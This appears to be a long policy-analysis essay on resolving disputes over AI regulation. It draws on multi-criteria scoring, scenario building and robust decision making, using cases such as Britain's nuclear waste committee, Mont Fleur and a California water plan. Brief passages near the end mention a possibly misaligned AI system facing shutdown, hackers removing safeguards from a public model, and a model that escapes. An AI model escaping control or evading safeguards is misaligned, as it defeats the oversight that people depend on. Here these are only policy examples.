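The British Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) left the most complete record of the method, including the scores, weights and tests. Its terms of reference required it to start from a blank sheet of paper. It began with 15 ideas, including burying the waste in ice sheets and launching it into the Sun, and eliminated most of them with ten pass-or-fail tests. It then compared 14 variants of the remaining options. Some involved storing the waste for up to 300 years, and others involved burying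 it deep in rock (geological disposal). One of the burial options, phased disposal, would leave the site open for a time so that the waste could be retrieved.

Specialists scored the variants on 27 criteria under 11 headings. Four citizens' panels, several thousand members of the public and 15 schools gave their views on what mattered most, and the committee's members then set the weights in public. They gave public safety in the first 300 years and security 23.3% of the weight each, and flexibility and avoiding a burden on future generations 16% each. Jobs and other economic effects got only 0.9%, because the committee was comparing types of facility and these effects depend largely on the site.

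For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, every form of geological disposal scored higher than every form of storage. But this result depended partly on the specialists' forecast that burial, unlike storage, would relieve future generations of a burden. At least one member disagreed, arguing that a failed burial site could become a burden and that good design and institutions could make storage less burdensome.

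The committee could test the critics' answer without settling this question. It gave geological disposal the same burden score as storage and used weights closer to those environmental groups preferred. The weight on the environment rose from 7.1% to 15.6%, and the weight on amenity (noise, traffic and appearance) from 1.7% to 10.7%. Geological disposal still came first, though only just ahead of underground stores near the existing sites. The result was less robust for uranium, where small changes in the weights would have put a central underground store first.

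CoRWM compared the options only over 300 years, because nobody could rely on waste stores to last longer. It judged the later safety of burial, the largest forecast involved, separately from the calculation. It also left out cost because the estimates were so uncertain. Members discussed the options as a whole alongside the scoring, and CoRWM described the model as a tool for exploring the problem, not a way of finding the right answer.

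The committee recommended geological disposal in July 2006, and ministers accepted the advice that October, as IEMA's *Radioactive waste disposal plan* (2006) reported. The UK Government still had to find a site, and its White Paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*, proposed working with communities that volunteered. CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018) called the choice "both clear and robust", although the committee was assessing its own earlier work.

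### Objections to the method

Critics object that the totals look more exact than they are, since a figure such as 83.2 comes from several people's guesses. Defenders reply that people who decide without scores are guessing too, and that a sensitivity test shows which guesses matter. This is a good reply as long as the tests cover what people disagree about. The British committee tested its critics' weights and scores, but it could not test events after 300 years because its model left them out.

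Another problem is that adding an option can change the order of the others when a group sets the ends of a scale by the best and worst options on the table. Suppose the legislature in the invented example starts with only two options, the rule and no rule. The rule is worse for innovation, so it scores 0 on that criterion instead of 40. If A keeps the weights at 0.8 and 0.2, the rule totals 75.2 and no rule totals 76, so A opposes the rule. Then somebody proposes a total ban on training large models, which nobody should choose because it is no safer than the rule and worse for innovation. The ban now scores 0 for innovation and the rule scores 40, so A supports the rule by 83.2 to 76.

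The mistake is in the weights. With only two options, the innovation scale covers a smaller difference, so its swing weight should fall from 0.2 to about 0.13. A then supports the rule whether or not the ban is on the list. Groups can avoid the problem by defining the ends of each scale before they list the options, or by resetting the weights whenever the range changes. Defining the scales first is safer in a heated dispute, because otherwise a party could add an extreme option to change the result.

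A weighted sum lets a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another, and some people refuse to make that trade-off. In the example, having no rule earns 20 points for innovation in the fast future even though its safety score is 0. Someone who thinks innovation would be worthless after a catastrophe would change the 20 to 0, which would lower the break-even probability from 18.75% to about 14%.

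Groups can deal with this by setting limits that no option may cross, as the British committee did with its pass-or-fail tests. British Columbia kept First Nations' historical grievances, such as the flooding of their land, out of the committees and negotiated over them separately. BC Hydro submitted its Bridge River plan in 2003 but could not complete it until the St'át'imc and the province signed their settlement in 2011.

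Even when the parties agree on a limit, their forecasts can still determine which options they accept. If A and B agreed to reject any option with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, A would reject having no rule and B would accept it. The British committee found the same problem with the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid serious risks even when the evidence is uncertain. Members could use it to argue for storage or for burial, depending on which risks they thought were greater.

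The most serious objection for AI policy is that whoever runs the exercise can steer it by influencing the list of criteria, the choice of experts and the weights. In the British case, fewer people from environmental groups took part in the scoring than the committee had hoped, especially in the workshop on safety, and the committee conceded that this might have produced too much agreement. Experts' scores also reflect values. Ruell and colleagues report that many scholars think scientists' own preferences inevitably affect which assumptions they make.

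AI would make this harder, because the two sides trust different experts, as the 2023 study found. One solution is for each party to calculate its own ranking from its own experts' scores and weights of its choosing. This produces no single answer, but the parties can swap one set of numbers at a time and see which swap changes the ranking.

The parties also have to decide when to set the weights. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, argue that people should see the trade-offs first, because weights fixed in advance can hide them. They studied a hypothetical lake that a town can pollute for profit until the water suddenly turns bad. The strategy with the best expected result did badly on every objective once they stopped assuming that the probabilities were known, an assumption that robust planning does not make.

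But parties who see the results before choosing their weights can pick weights that give the answer they want. B could drop its safety weight to 0.7 and call its opposition to the rule a matter of principle, and nobody could prove otherwise. The parties would do better to write down their weights before they see any totals. They could still change them after looking at the trade-offs, as long as they explained the change to the other side.

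## Building scenarios together

The calculations so far used two invented futures, one fast and one slow. Real parties would have to describe the futures before scoring a policy in them, and a party whose expected future is missing has little reason to accept the result. Scenario building lets opposed parties write the descriptions together.

A *scenario* describes what could happen, a forecast estimates how likely or how large something is, and a vision describes a future that people want. For the two towns that disagreed about a flood wall, a story in which the river rises by a metre, insurers leave and businesses follow is a scenario. "The river will probably rise by a metre" is a forecast, and a picture of two prosperous towns beside a restored river is a vision.

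People often confuse scenarios with forecasts and visions. *AI 2027* reads like a scenario, but the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, calls it a descriptive forecast in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) points out that companies usually write scenarios about conditions they can't control, whereas a country can choose some of its futures. Some of South Africa's scenario writers therefore told people which future to prefer as well as what might happen. Governments and AI companies can influence the pace of AI, so their scenarios could also turn into visions.

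### How a group builds scenarios

If a legislature wants supporters and opponents of the AI licensing law to build scenarios together, it needs a convener whom both sides respect and who favours neither outcome. Adam Kahane, who ran South Africa's best-known scenario exercise, sets out this condition in his introduction to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992). Team members should have influence among their own people but need not hold office, and everyone with a stake should find someone on the team who shares their point of view. Kahane also advises keeping the exercise separate from formal negotiations, because people speak more freely when they aren't making commitments.

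The team lists the forces that could shape the future, such as the supply of chips, investment and public trust. Members rank each force by importance and uncertainty. Important forces that are fairly predictable go into every scenario. The scenarios differ on the forces that are both important and uncertain.

The simplest method takes two of these uncertainties and gives each two outcomes, which makes a grid of four futures. In the 1980s, a team at the South African mining company Anglo-American asked whether the United States and Japan would cooperate or fight over trade, and whether the United States and the Soviet Union would reach détente or continue the arms race. The team drew three global scenarios from the four combinations, since not every combination needs its own scenario.

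For the licensing law, the team might ask whether AI will automate AI research by 2030 and whether organisations will adopt AI quickly. The answers form a grid of four futures, and the team can work out what a nine-month licence would do in each.

| | Organisations adopt AI slowly | Organisations adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Checks come at the right stage and delay few customers | Checks come at the right stage, but many customers wait nine months |
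| People still lead AI research | The licence costs little and prevents little | Most harm comes from careless use, which the licence doesn't cover |

The grid splits "fast or slow" into two questions that can have different answers. Neither Kokotajlo's group nor Narayanan and Kapoor rely on quick adoption, so both could accept the top left cell as a possible future, but they would disagree about what would happen next.

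For each cell, the team writes a story that runs from today to the end date. Members who didn't write it then challenge it, asking whether the money and chips in the story would exist and whether companies and governments would behave that way. Next, the team tests each policy against the stories, noting where it fails and how to repair it. In this example, money to strengthen the defences of hospitals and utilities would fill the gap in the bottom right cell.

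Two uncertainties are often too few. The UK government's scientists consulted more than 70 experts in 2023 and chose five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The scientists compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Planners call this technique morphological analysis.

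### The Mont Fleur scenarios

Twenty-two South Africans met at the Mont Fleur conference centre, near Cape Town, in September 1991 to write stories about their country's next ten years. Nelson Mandela had left prison the year before, and the first election open to all races was more than two years away. The economist Pieter le Roux organised the exercise instead of the conference a sponsor had wanted. The team included politicians, activists, trade unionists, academics and business people, all taking part in a personal capacity.

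The team held three workshops, each lasting three days. It began with 30 stories, kept the nine that seemed plausible and consistent, and reduced those to four. It dropped one story, in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa, because the other members didn't believe it could happen. A member of the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, proposed a story about achieving growth through repression, a subject Kahane thought a left-wing party debate would normally have excluded.

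In Ostrich, the government and its opponents fail to reach a settlement and minority rule continues. In Lame Duck, they settle, but the transition is slow and indecisive. In Icarus, a new government quickly adopts popular economic policies that it can't sustain. In Flight of the Flamingos, sustainable policies bring growth and democracy. The team published a 14-page report in a national newspaper, made a video and presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups.

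By Kahane's account, the members never agreed on a solution to the crisis, but they agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly limited majority rule and socialism would all fail. They could rule out these options without deciding which future was most likely. A deadlocked legislature could use the same kind of agreement.

Some evidence suggests that the Mont Fleur scenarios had a lasting influence on the members. Trevor Manuel became finance minister, and Tito Mboweni became governor of the Reserve Bank. According to a post on the South African blog site Thought Leader, Mboweni said at his inauguration in 1999 that "we are not Icarus". Manuel said that the path from Mont Fleur to the government's later economic strategy was not a straight line, but that he had internalised the scenarios.

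The effect of the stories is hard to separate from that of the meetings around them. After the team presented its work to cabinet ministers, Derek Keys, a minister in the white-led government, showed the members his own slides on the economy, which persuaded them that the country was much poorer than they had thought. Manuel discussed the slides with Mandela, who soon told a newspaper that delay in the negotiations could destroy the economy. The immediate cause of Mandela's warning seems to have been new facts from an opponent, but the scenarios probably made Manuel readier to listen, since he recalled that the team was trying to understand the Icarus scenario at the time.

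Researchers have not settled how much the Mont Fleur exercise mattered. *Breaking the mould* (Segal, 2007) treats the ideas from three South African scenario exercises as one of many sets of influences on the transition. Galer describes a study for the United Nations Development Programme that relied mainly on interviews with Mont Fleur participants. The study concluded that one could call the project "a spectacular success", but also that such forums were typical of South Africa at the time. Later interviews can't establish what the participants believed beforehand, or what they would have believed without the workshops. Galer, a former scenario planner, left open whether the exercises helped build a political consensus.

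The team was also less divided than the country. Kahane said the members came from across the ideological spectrum, but the team's own report called the group left-of-centre. The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenting party, took no part, which Kahane regretted. Some critics saw much of South Africa's scenario work as a campaign by large companies to turn the new government against social spending, and Galer found some truth in this. The charge fits Mont Fleur less well, since a German foundation and a Swiss agency paid for it. Still, the Icarus scenario forecast that the left's economic programme would fail, and people who rejected this had little reason to trust the scenarios.

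### The quarrel over a shared climate scenario

Climate researchers share scenarios for a different reason. If two teams assume different emissions, they can't easily tell whether their results differ because of their models. Nobody knows what future emissions will be, so modellers use a handful of scenarios that span a wide range, as Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains. An international project called ScenarioMIP coordinates the work.

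In 2011 researchers developed four emissions scenarios. They intended one of them, RCP8.5, as a "very high baseline emission scenario", with warming of nearly 5°C above preindustrial temperatures, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters warned in *Nature* that people were treating this unlikely, high-risk future as "business as usual", in a passage quoted by GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*. The label may have encouraged the mistake, because a reader who remembers "baseline" but forgets "very high" will take the scenario for a forecast.

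In April 2026, van Vuuren and Ziehn (2026) described a new set of scenarios with high, medium and low levels of climate change in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the old high emissions had become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. In May, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*, President Trump declared that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The committee, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had made no such admission, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) pointed out in *Factcheck*.

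The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 became implausible partly because governments acted on climate change. AI scenarios could be misread in a similar way. If governments slowed AI development and no sudden jump in capabilities followed, opponents could cite this as proof that the warnings had been wrong, even if the slowdown had prevented the jump.

The new scenarios have not ended the dispute. The high scenario assumes emissions as high as the modellers consider plausible, consistent with a rollback of current climate policy, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post*. Under it, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to bring RCP8.5 back, and objected that they had called the scenarios "forecasts". Both sides accept that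 RCP8.5 itself is implausible but disagree about how to use its successor.

The modellers consulted researchers and users in several rounds, but not to settle a dispute between supporters and opponents of climate policy. Their scenarios gave scientists a common reference without committing anyone else to use it as the modellers intended.

### Who wrote the AI scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, organises five scenarios by whether automated research makes AI advance quickly or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors control advanced AI. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. In Plateau, companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap, modest AI spreads and people have time to adapt. In the other, hackers remove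 the safeguards from a powerful public model and overwhelm small firms and local governments.

The two variables only summarise a longer procedure. The team listed 25 parameters, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations of answers. It then examined the answers in pairs and threes to remove inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations. For example, it ruled out combinations with a US-China AI arms race but no automated AI research. It grouped the rest into ten narratives and revised them with 20 outside experts.

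The think tank wrote these scenarios for policymakers, rather than having opposed parties write them together, and excluded people with direct industry ties to avoid commercial influence. The experts that the Centre for Future Generations lists include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor. The Plateau story, the closest to a slow future, is also out of date, because it describes progress levelling off further in late 2026, whereas AI has kept improving quickly.

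*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. To make these concrete, it extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months for software. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before, so a doubling that took seven months would be followed by one that took a little over six.

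OECD staff interviewed nine experts, some of whom thought superintelligence was possible by 2030 while others doubted that AI would match people for decades. The interviews were separate and the staff wrote the scenarios, so experts with opposed forecasts contributed without working together. Hobbs and Docherty had also advised the Centre for Future Generations, so the two sets of scenarios are not fully independent. The OECD's evidence ended in October 2025, and AI has already passed the level where it stays until 2030 in the stalled scenario.

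The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026 and offered them as a shared baseline for all departments. It assumed no new action by the British government. The office added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and wrote five scenarios, from Slow Burn to Take-Off. Even the lowest capability score represents AI much more capable than the systems of 2026, so none of the scenarios covers a stall in AI progress. Experts from government, universities and industry took part only as advisers to a team that needed a common text.

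The AI Futures Project proposes a different use of scenarios, called scenario scrutiny, in which anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether any company or government has a reason to act differently. The group's example is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In the story, an American company must decide whether to shut down a powerful system that might be misaligned, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't settle that decision.

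The group found a flaw in its plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. *AI 2040*, its later plan for a verified slowdown, has the same general form.

Here too, one group writes the story and others criticise it afterwards. Opposed parties could instead take turns writing and criticising. Supporters of the licensing law would write a story in which it succeeds, and opponents would look for the point where companies would move their training abroad. Then the opponents would write a story in which a country without the law does well. A critic can find a flaw in a plan without believing the forecast behind it, so the exercise could be useful even if the parties still disagreed about the baseline.

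### How scenarios can mislead

Every detail a writer adds makes a story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Yet added detail tends to make a story seem more likely to readers, because people judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and calls relying too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk. It replies that abstract arguments leave even more confusion unnoticed, that outside reviewers can find the gaps, and that people should write several scenarios and choose policies that work in many of them.

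Vividness helps scenarios spread. Galer judged the set by the South African financial companies Old Mutual and Nedcor more rigorous than Anglo-American's or Mont Fleur's. The companies presented it to over 45,000 people, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 for Anglo-American's, yet it seemed to be less well known among planners. Scenarios for a dispute over AI would need to give each side's future equal space and equally good writing, because a future with only a paragraph would probably seem less likely than one with a full story.

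Scenarios also reflect the people who choose them. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful public models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it considered misuse more important for policy. It did write one ending in which smaller public models do a lot of good. The British writers generally assumed that better AI leads to wider adoption, but conceded that high capability could coexist with low adoption. None of the five scenarios describes that combination, which is close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

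Defenders can point out that both teams published their assumptions, so a critic can see what is missing and add it, but opposed parties would still need a rule for which stories to keep. At Mont Fleur, the group kept a story if its supporters convinced the others that it was plausible. In a dispute over AI, that rule would let each side veto the future that the other expects. It would be better to keep any story that one party will defend, unless the others can show that it contradicts itself or the known facts.

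Giving every scenario equal prominence is the hardest of these problems to fix. None of the three AI sets gives probabilities, but a reader who sees five scenarios side by side may assume that each has a 20% chance. The Centre for Future Generations, however, says that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, and the OECD's experts mostly expected something like its two middle scenarios. In the earlier invented example, the rule was worth adopting if the fast future had more than a 12.5% chance, so a reader who assumed 20% would support it merely because there were five scenarios.

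Hobbs and colleagues reply that the evidence is too uncertain to support probabilities, and any single set of numbers would restart the baseline dispute. The parties could instead print each side's own probabilities next to the stories. Readers would then see how much the sides disagree and could compare both figures with the policy's break-even probability.

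## Choosing policies that work under every party's forecast

A legislature that has to choose a policy with five scenarios and no agreed probabilities can use robust planning. Analysts test each policy in every scenario, including those that only one party believes, and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. If the legislature planned for the most likely scenario instead, the parties would go back to arguing about which one that is.

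Planners use this approach under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risk, which can be measured, from uncertainty, which can't. Insurers have enough records to calculate the chance of a car crash, but nobody has comparable records for how people will use a region's land in fifty years. AI fits the definition of deep uncertainty well, since people at the CSET workshop had four different models of automated research, and Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for an intelligence explosion.

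Experts also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Every year the US Federal Reserve asks economists to forecast economic growth as a range that they are 90% sure will contain the true figure. Kalra and colleagues report that growth fell outside the range in six of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, when about two misses would be expected if the economists' confidence were justified.

### Agreeing on assumptions or on decisions

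Most planners first settle the assumptions and then compare the options. Kalra and colleagues call this order "agree-on-assumptions" and use a plan to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest kind, to show how it can fail. Engineers estimated the defences would cost $20 billion to build and operate. An analyst finds the benefit by multiplying the damage from a flood by the chance of one in each year and adding up the years, with later years counting for less because economists discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of damage avoided in fifty years counts as about 3 cents today. At 3% it counts as about 23 cents. American regulations require analysts to try both rates.

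| Assumptions | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The hurricane has a 1 in 500 chance each year and does $25 billion of damage | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| The chance rises fivefold over the century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| The chance rises fivefold and a flood costs $60 billion | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

Side effects could halve these figures, since better defences might draw more people into danger, or double them, since the defences might bring jobs and income to the city. The benefit therefore ranges from $0.6 billion to $92 billion. The $20 billion cost falls within that range, so any party can reach the conclusion it wants by choosing assumptions that a reasonable person might accept.

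The hurricane forecast explains only part of the gap. At a 7% discount rate, the highest figure in the table is still under $10 billion after doubling, so the defences would not pay for themselves. Two people with the same forecast could vote differently because one used 3% and the other 7%. The choice of rate depends partly on how much a person thinks today's taxpayers owe later generations.

Putting probabilities on the assumptions doesn't solve the problem. An analyst could give a one-third chance that the hurricane stays a 1 in 500 event and a two-thirds chance that it becomes a 1 in 100 event by 2100, but past storms can't confirm those figures if the climate is changing. The result can also depend heavily on the least understood possibilities. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the chance of extreme climate damage shrinks slowly enough as the damage grows, the best policy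 under a cost-benefit analysis is to stop all greenhouse gas emissions immediately.

Kalra and colleagues propose the opposite order, "agree-on-decisions". Analysts start with the options and test each one under many sets of assumptions, including every party's own. They then look for the conditions in which each option fails. The parties still have to argue about whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, but they can ignore every uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice.

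*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* applies both kinds of analysis to the same investment. In the version with full probabilities, the analysts supplied all their judgements at the start, and the recommendation not to upgrade early followed from them by deduction. Someone who rejects the starting probabilities learns little from such a recommendation.

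### A water plan in 200 futures

One widely used version of the second order is *robust decision making*. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) divides it into four steps. The participants define their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails. Finally, the participants weigh the trade-offs of fixing those weaknesses, and often return to the first step with a better plan.

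The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, tried this from 2007 with analysts from RAND. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and about six times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Results from 21 climate models suggested that the region's winter rain and snow were more likely to fall, by as much as 20%, than to rise, by up to about 10%.

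Under the agency's cost limit, the plan would fail in any future where the total, including the price of covering shortages, was at least 20% above the expected cost. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) puts that limit at $3.75 billion. The analysts assumed that the agency would cover shortages by buying imported water at about two and a half times the current cost.

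They then ran the 2005 plan through 200 futures that differed in climate, in the price of imports, and in how well the agency met its own targets. It broke the limit in about 120 of them.

To find out why, the analysts used scenario discovery, in which a program looks for a simple description of the futures where a plan fails. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, gives two measures of a good description. Density is the share of matching futures in which the plan fails, and coverage is the share of all failures that match the description. A description with high coverage and low density includes most of the failures but also many futures in which the plan worked.

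A combination of three of the six uncertainties in the analysis accounted for the failures: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching the underground basin dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well. The managers could then ask how likely this combination was instead of debating the climate in general.

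The analysts next compared nine plans. Some fixed all investments in advance. Under the others, called adaptive plans, the agency would check its reserves every five years and act if they fell below a set level. Making the 2005 plan adaptive, with no other change, reduced failures from about 120 to 30. Doing everything at once removed almost all failures, but the managers worried about staff time and political support. They chose an adaptive plan that started recycling earlier and stored more water from wet years. It failed in 25 futures.

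The 120 failures do not mean that the 2005 plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the futures to cover the plausible range and did not weight them by likelihood. According to RAND, precipitation declined in all 200 futures, since earlier runs had shown that the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or grew wetter.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. They were describing their own project, but the result is believable, partly because the doubters had little to lose: the agency expected recycling and saving water to cost less than imports whatever happened to the climate. Few contested AI policies cost less than the alternatives under every forecast, and a pause in development certainly doesn't.

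### Insurance and lake levels

Terrorism insurance was a harder political case, and the dispute was largely about a baseline. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law that protected insurers against the largest losses, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the law. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money.

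The RAND analysts tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. Both government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. At almost any other share, the law saved taxpayers money, because without it more owners would be uninsured and Congress would compensate them.

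With this analysis, legislators no longer had to forecast the next attack, which none of them could do. Instead, they had to judge how Congress would treat ruined property owners, and they had a good idea of that. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the law anyway.

A study of Lake Superior shows how people can evaluate policies together while keeping their own forecasts. The United States and Canada appointed a board to review the structures that control the lake's outflow. Shipping, hydroelectric, boating and environmental groups each said which lake levels they could not accept. Analysts then worked out which climates would produce those levels under each operating plan, without using any climate forecast.

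The board considered how plausible those climates were only after that, and members could rely on different evidence. Some trusted only climate models, others only historical records. Kalra and colleagues report that the choice narrowed to two plans that did best over a very wide range of climates. Even these failed in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended adjusting the plan as conditions changed.

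### Regret and a third option

When no option is best in every future, analysts often compare options by *regret*, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. In an example from Kalra and colleagues, a local government is choosing among three plans for a forested river basin, and its four experts disagree about future rainfall and timber demand. One plan does best if the past repeats, but scores −2 in a wetter future where the best plan scores 3, so its regret there is 5. The other two plans never have a regret above 1. The officials can drop the first plan without deciding which expert is right.

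The earlier example had only two options, no rule or a rule that costs 10 and leaves harm of 20 in the fast future. Suppose the legislature could also prepare and wait, spending 2 on training inspectors, drafting the rule and measuring AI progress. If the fast future arrives, the legislature brings in the rule for 10, but slightly late, so the harm is 25. Spending and harm then total 37 in the fast future and 2 in the slow one, provided the legislature always notices the fast future in time.

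| Option | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Largest regret | Expected cost for A | Expected cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Rule now | 10 | 30 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Prepare and wait | 2 | 37 | 7 | 12.5 | 3.75 |

The regret of having no rule is 70 in the fast future, where the best option costs 30. The rule has a regret of 10 in the slow future, where the best option costs nothing. Preparing has a regret of 2 in the slow future and 7 in the fast one. An analyst who picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, a principle called *minimax regret*, would therefore choose preparing, without needing any probabilities.

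The parties can also reach this choice using their own probabilities. For A, who gives the fast future a 30% chance, preparing has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 37 = 12.5. For B, who gives it 5%, the expected cost is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 37 = 3.75. Each figure is the lowest in its column. A and B disagreed when they had only two options, but now both prefer preparing, although neither has changed its forecast.

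Preparing has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of the fast future between about 3% and 53%. Someone who puts it at 1% would want no rule, and someone at 60% would want the rule now. The compromise therefore suits a wide range of forecasts, and a mediator can check whether every party's forecast falls within it.

Preparing a rule can also help with disputes that aren't about forecasts. Party D shared A's forecast but valued the freedom and products lost under the rule at 30. D now loses them only if the fast future arrives, so D's expected loss is 18.5 with preparation and 30 with no rule. Party C expects companies to evade the rule, so it would still narrowly prefer no rule to preparing one.

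Both parties prefer the third option here because preparing takes little effort and a short delay does little damage. If waiting left harm of 45 in the fast future, A would again want the rule now, while B would still want to prepare. They would then disagree about how much harm a delay would do. That question is narrower than when AI will automate research, and the CSET participants were already discussing it when they argued over the gap between automation inside AI companies and its effects outside.

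### Three worldviews and one lake

Narayanan and Kapoor call the two main positions on AI "worldviews". Lempert and Turner's *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (2020) adapts robust decision making to disputes between worldviews. Like Singh and colleagues, Lempert and Turner used a hypothetical lake whose water could suddenly turn bad from pollution. In their version, new development would help some of the town's residents and hurt others, and nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take before that happens.

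They took three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which links people's views of danger to their ideas about how society should work. Roughly, egalitarians think nature is fragile, individualists think it can recover from most things, and hierarchists think experts can manage it within limits.

Lempert and Turner first solved the problem separately for each worldview, using its own beliefs and goals. Each solution was a rule with four settings: a target for pollution, the strictness of regulation above the target, the response to warning signs, and the amount of job training for a given level of unemployment.

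They then judged each solution from the other two standpoints. The egalitarians' favourite rule, for example, might do badly if the lake behaved as the individualists expected. Lempert explains they measured regret as the distance between a solution and the nearest of the solutions the other worldview would consider best. They put the results in a table called a utopia-dystopia matrix. A worldview's favourite rule leads to a utopia if the world turns out as that group expects, and can lead to a dystopia if it doesn't.

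Finally, they looked for a compromise by changing the form of the rule to make it more acceptable to egalitarians. The town would regulate pollution at a constant level until economic activity became clean enough to meet a threshold. They then searched for rules of this form that did well under several worldviews at once. A comparable AI law might keep its checks equally strict until developers met a fixed safety standard, so that worried legislators would not have to trust a regulator to tighten the checks in time.

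Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, welcomes the approach because it doesn't ask anyone to change their mind. She argues that people often change their minds during a workshop, then change them back when they return to their colleagues and allies. A compromise that depends on their new views then collapses.

Linnerooth-Bayer draws on a three-year process in a small Italian town at risk from landslides. Researchers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three explanations of the problem: overdevelopment of the mountain, heavier rain, and a shortage of money. Participants chose the explanation closest to their own view and rewrote it. Each group then designed its preferred measures with technical experts, and the groups negotiated a compromise. The process didn't use Lempert and Turner's calculations, though Linnerooth-Bayer thinks they would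 have helped at the last stage. It is evidence for letting each side work out its own plan before they negotiate.

Linnerooth-Bayer doubts that the calculations will be easy to use with real people, because their complexity could exclude some participants. She also thinks such tools have a mixed record in negotiations. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, shares her concern about complexity and warns that it could make people trust the analysis less. He argues that analysts should first ask the parties what concerns them about the decision and then build a model to address those concerns, rather than take the worldviews from theory. This seems the better advice for AI, where the two sides have published their assumptions at length and neither matches any of the three types.

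The lake study's results are also less firm than they look. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, rebuilt the three worldviews with the same parameters and got significantly different strategies. They found only one strategy for the egalitarians, while the original study found several. They used different software and did not know the original's random starting point. They also followed the original in running each search for 10,000 rounds, although their tests suggested that it would take about 80,000 for every search to settle. A longer search might change both sets of results.

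Schönwandt and colleagues then replaced the three worldviews with 49 profiles, built from combinations of four values such as wealth and care for nature. The best strategies for these profiles differed widely. Three groups may find a compromise that 49 could not, which is a concern for legislatures, whose members seldom divide into just two groups.

### What analysts have tried on AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes using robust decision making in AI companies' safety policies. These policies already tie stricter safeguards to particular capabilities, but each mainly governs one company's own decisions. Mengesha worries about failures that extend beyond one company, such as a model that escapes but cannot improve itself, so that nobody knows how serious the danger is.

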